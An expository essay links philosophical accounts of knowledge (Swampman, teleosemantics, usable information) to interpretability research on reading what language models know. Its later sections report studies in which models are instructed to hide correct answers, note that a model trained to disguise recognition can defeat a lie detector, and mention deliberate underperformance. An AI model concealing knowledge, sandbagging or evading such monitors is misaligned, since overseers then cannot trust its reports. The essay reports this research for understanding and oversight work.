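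Kumar's complaint matters for Flint's investigator, who may have only the present state of the container. In the Game of Life she can't always work out the past, even in principle, because many boards lead to the same next board. Two identical patches of cells could have different histories, and on a historical theory only one of them might have any meaning.

Philosophers discuss this problem using a thought experiment called Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The copy talks and makes plans just as Davidson would. But natural selection had no part in making him, so if meaning depends on selection, his thoughts are not about anything.

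Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025) treats this as a choice between two senses of "optimized". Something is optimized in the historical sense if some process actually optimized it. It is optimized in the structural sense if it is arranged as if for a purpose, so that an observer can predict it well by assuming one. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense, and so is a patch of gas whose atoms happen, for an instant, to spell "1+1=2". If the structural sense is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts are meaningful but the gas means something too, whereas requiring the historical sense rules out meaning in both cases.

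Demski could accept either sense. If he chose the historical one, he would add that Swampman's brain starts correcting his thoughts as soon as he looks around, so they would soon acquire meaning in the ordinary way, whereas the gas disperses at once. He also cites Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, which compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. A story about another chemical that behaves just like water doesn't refute that discovery, and Papineau thinks that Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics either. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025), disagrees that such stories are useless to science. He argues that even an outlandish thought experiment can illustrate how scientists reason, without being an example of what they study.

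James Diacoumis, whose comment had prompted Demski's essay, thought that the structural sense was no longer teleosemantics, but he offered a way to separate Swampman from the gas. A frog's visual system produces a state when a fly passes, and its motor system uses that state to aim the tongue. Swampman's brain has parts that produce and use states in this way, and the gas has none. This would suit Flint's investigator, who could look for such parts without knowing their history. Diacoumis acknowledged that several parts of a system might count as the user of a state, and that without a history it may be unclear which of them determines what the state means.

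### "The inescapability of knowledge"

Flint summed up his search in a separate essay, "The inescapability of knowledge". He had come to think that knowledge can't consist of a correspondence between map and territory, because such correspondences are "common as pig tracks". A rock in orbit corresponds to the Earth below it. The hairs on a person's head, struck by countless photons, probably correspond to the room in more detail than any thought the person could put into words. But Varma's point about noise applies to the hairs too, and Flint gives no measurement. His examples are also evidence only that correspondence in general is too common to define knowledge, and a special kind might still define it.

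Flint considers four ways to narrow the definition of knowledge. If knowledge requires the ability to predict, a chemistry textbook has none, since it can't answer questions. If it requires only a map and a decoder, an ordinary rock would contain as much knowledge of chemistry as the textbook, provided a superintelligence could work out chemistry from the rock. If knowledge is relative to a reader, Flint worries about losing the objective difference between a careful history of a battle and a book of invented stories about it. He says that defining knowledge as whatever helps an agent reach its goals only restates the question.

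Flint's hardest case is a more detailed version of the alien artifact he had described to Leong. Its makers have inscribed it with a theory of spaceship design. The inscription begins with pictures of simple things, uses them to explain how to decode a section in finer print, and continues in this way until it reaches the theory. Flint compares the artifact with a recorder that has drifted through space collecting data, from which a sufficiently intelligent mind could derive the same theory. The recorder almost certainly corresponds to the universe in more detail. Neither object can predict anything by itself, and a capable enough reader could make the same predictions from either. Flint is still sure that they differ. He believes there is something general to discover about how evidence becomes organized into a form that is useful for planning, and he rejects the idea that knowledge is an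 illusion or just a collection of engineering tricks that happen to work.

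## Reading what an AI system knows from its internals

Flint's argument matters to anyone who hopes to learn what an AI system knows without trusting its answers, though the essay doesn't mention neural networks. A snapshot of a network's activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so an investigator who compares them with the world and finds no match can't conclude that the network has no map.

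An AI researcher has advantages over the investigator of the shipping container. She can run the same network on thousands of inputs, record every number inside it, and change any of them to see what happens, so she doesn't have to rely on a single configuration. Not knowing the encoding is a bigger problem, because she has to find a decoder. A network may also store information that it can't use, like the data recorder in Flint's example.

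### A limit on the effort of decoding

Flint's readers proposed limiting the decoder to deal with unusable information. One of them defined the knowledge in a region as the number of yes-or-no questions about a subject that an observer new to the subject could answer by examining the region with a fixed amount of effort. An ordinary rock would then hold little knowledge of human affairs, because reading the imprint they left on it would take enormous work. The reader accepted that checking the observer's answers requires someone who already knows the right ones.

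Flint welcomed the limit and illustrated it with four sources of chemical knowledge: a textbook, the journal papers from which one could work out the textbook, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment and materials that could produce the data. One could answer more questions with each source than with the one before it, but only with more effort.

He said that effort and the generality, or usefulness, of the questions still needed definitions. Someone with the apparatus can easily find out what a particular flask weighs, but a person with a goal is more likely to ask which reactions produce a certain molecule, and that takes far less work to answer from the textbook. Counting questions doesn't capture this difference because, as the reader had noticed, one can ask whether an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms, less than 10.1, and so on without end.

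Another commenter suggested that knowledge is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. Flint replied that notches in a piece of wood could be a very simple record of the moon's path over many nights. He said the notches would still not guide action the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook were stored in a more complicated form.

Chloe Thompson tried to make the idea exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. If K(x) is the complexity of a fact x, and K(x|r) is its complexity when the program can also read the region r, she proposed that r's knowledge of x is

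K(x) − K(x|r).

She soon withdrew the proposal because she had confused the length of a program with the time it takes to run. A few lines of code can try every possible key to an encrypted file, but with a 256-bit key this would take longer than the age of the universe. By her measure, the encrypted file would still contain almost as much knowledge as a readable copy, provided the program could recognize the right result. She also found that the average of her measure over many cases is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

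A more suitable measure counts only the information that a chosen set of decoders can extract. Machine-learning researchers call it usable information, or V-information, where V is the set of permitted decoders:

I_V(R→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|R).

The first term is the best permitted decoder's uncertainty about X, in bits, when it can't see the region R. The second is the same quantity when the decoder can see R. If V contains every possible decoder, the result is ordinary mutual information.

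The sixteen-cell map shows how much the extractable information depends on V. Suppose again that all 65,536 territories are equally likely and that the computer always flips the first and third columns. Decoders that read one cell at a time and apply the same rule to every cell extract nothing from the file, but they extract all 16 bits if they may use a different rule for each column.

Usable information also describes the data recorder case better than mutual information does. A machine that turns its recordings into a model can't gain mutual information with the world, but it can gain usable information, because a simple decoder may be able to get an answer from the model that it couldn't get from the recordings. Flint's two gaps remain, since someone still has to decide how much effort to allow and the measure doesn't rank questions by generality. The first gap is now an explicit part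 of the formula, the choice of V.

### Probes that are too weak or too strong

Researchers who study neural networks make a similar choice when they use a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in that activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022. They trained it to continue lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the experiment with a story in which a creature overhears an Othello game and calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. The players later find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches their board. Anyone could recognize this grid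 by its resemblance to the board, but Othello-GPT had no such grid to look at, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the network's moves changed to suit it, which is evidence that the network was using the information.

Linear probes did poorly at first, when researchers used them to classify pieces as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the probes worked well when used to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Since the players alternate, the network's encoding reverses the colors at every turn, much as the key in the sixteen-cell example reverses alternate columns. The earlier probes did poorly even though the network contained a map, because researchers had described the map's contents in the wrong terms.

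Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labeled examples to show which feature belonged to which square. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worry that a world model found with a supervised probe might be in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. Matching the features without labels makes it less likely that the board came from the probe.

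A probe that is too powerful can seem to find a map in any data. Suppose the sixteen-cell file is a row of coin tosses, and a researcher records 1,000 runs. A probe that memorizes which file went with which territory will get nearly all of these runs right, because few files occur twice. On a new run, it will do no better than guessing. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held back from training.

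Altering a network's activity and testing on new examples may still not be enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the activity mapped to one variable with the corresponding activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

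Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. In one, a language model is given text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm keeps track of the order of the names. It fitted a model of 410 million parameters almost perfectly when the mapping was non-linear and had eight layers. This was true at every stage of training, and also before training, when the model's weights were random.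 In another experiment, an algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs fitted a small random network with over 80% accuracy.

The mapping for the name task failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, so a demanding test can expose some false maps. But the 80% figure came from held-out examples, which means an ordinary test set may not be demanding enough. Linear mappings followed the language model's real ability more closely. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for preferring linear mappings.

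The result is close to Newman's objection to Russell. When the mapping can be chosen freely, as when cells can be paired freely, it means very little that a match exists. Researchers had proposed ways to restrict probes, such as testing how much a probe can memorize or counting the bits needed to describe it, but Sutter and colleagues report that these never settled the debate. They recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think the network encodes the facts linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

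### A world model recovered from behavior

Richens and colleagues ignore a network's internals, so they don't have to choose a probe. They prove that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of multi-stage goals, anyone can recover an approximate model of its environment from how it chooses its actions.

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. For any goal of up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

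To estimate P, the investigator offers the agent a choice of two goals. Over a series of attempts at action a in state s, it can aim to reach s′ at most k times or more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first, and the switching point indicates how often the action leads to s′. The error in the estimate is at most

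√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 stages, the error is at most about 0.075. With 10,001 stages, it is at most about 0.0075.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to those that can't see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

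The theorem is similar to Flint's requirement that every goal-directed entity must accumulate knowledge, but it covers fewer entities. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals that concern only the next step without learning a world model. If such an agent exerts goal-directed influence, a definition of knowledge as having this kind of world model would fail Flint's requirement.

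The theorem also does not locate knowledge in a physical region, because the procedure examines only what the agent does. Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude what the agent "knows" or to claim that it uses the recovered model. They add that if an agent plans badly, the procedure may miss knowledge that a probe might find. An agent that failed on purpose would pose a similar problem.

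### What language models leave unsaid

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that researchers can read knowledge a language model withholds, because its experiments use questions with known answers. It adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

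Dingeto starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. The average difference between the model's activity at the right option and at the wrong ones gives a direction in the space of possible activity. For a new question, the model seems to recognize the option where its activity lies furthest in this direction. The decoder is simple and linear, so it has little capacity to construct a map that isn't already in the model's activity.

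Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The method identified the concealed answers with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions the models couldn't answer and 0.25 for guessing. The models also seem to use the signal that the method detects. When Dingeto added it to a wrong option, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same size.

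After developers used "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge from a model, the signal fell to the level seen for questions the model had never been able to answer. But a little further training can bring some of that knowledge back, so a missing signal doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Dingeto also acknowledges that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method, so it can't be relied on for the kind of system that worried Flint most.

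A probe can also outperform a model's answers when the model isn't hiding anything. In one experiment from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model classified conclusions as logically valid or invalid. It always answered "yes", so it was right half the time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in about 96% of comparisons. But the model also favored "yes" over "no" more strongly when the conclusion was valid, so moving the threshold between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%.

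*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, unlike Dingeto's test, doesn't need a list of candidate answers. The method trains one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. In one case, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculating tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this.

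However, a full language model is a powerful decoder, and rewarding accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the descriptions used a private code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But they also found that the descriptions contained many false statements about the text the model had been reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier test of a similar system in which the descriptions were enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activity. A description can therefore identify a state, as a serial number would, without being a good account of its contents.

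Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions reveal facts that a model can't report. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when reading descriptions of its own activity than when reading the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained information that Qwen3-8B failed to use when reading it directly.

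The descriptions were less helpful for explaining behavior. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and tried to tell from the descriptions whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor improvements to the method helped much. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested several ways of reading a model's activity, including this one, to predict whether changing the prompt would change the model's behavior. None did better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.
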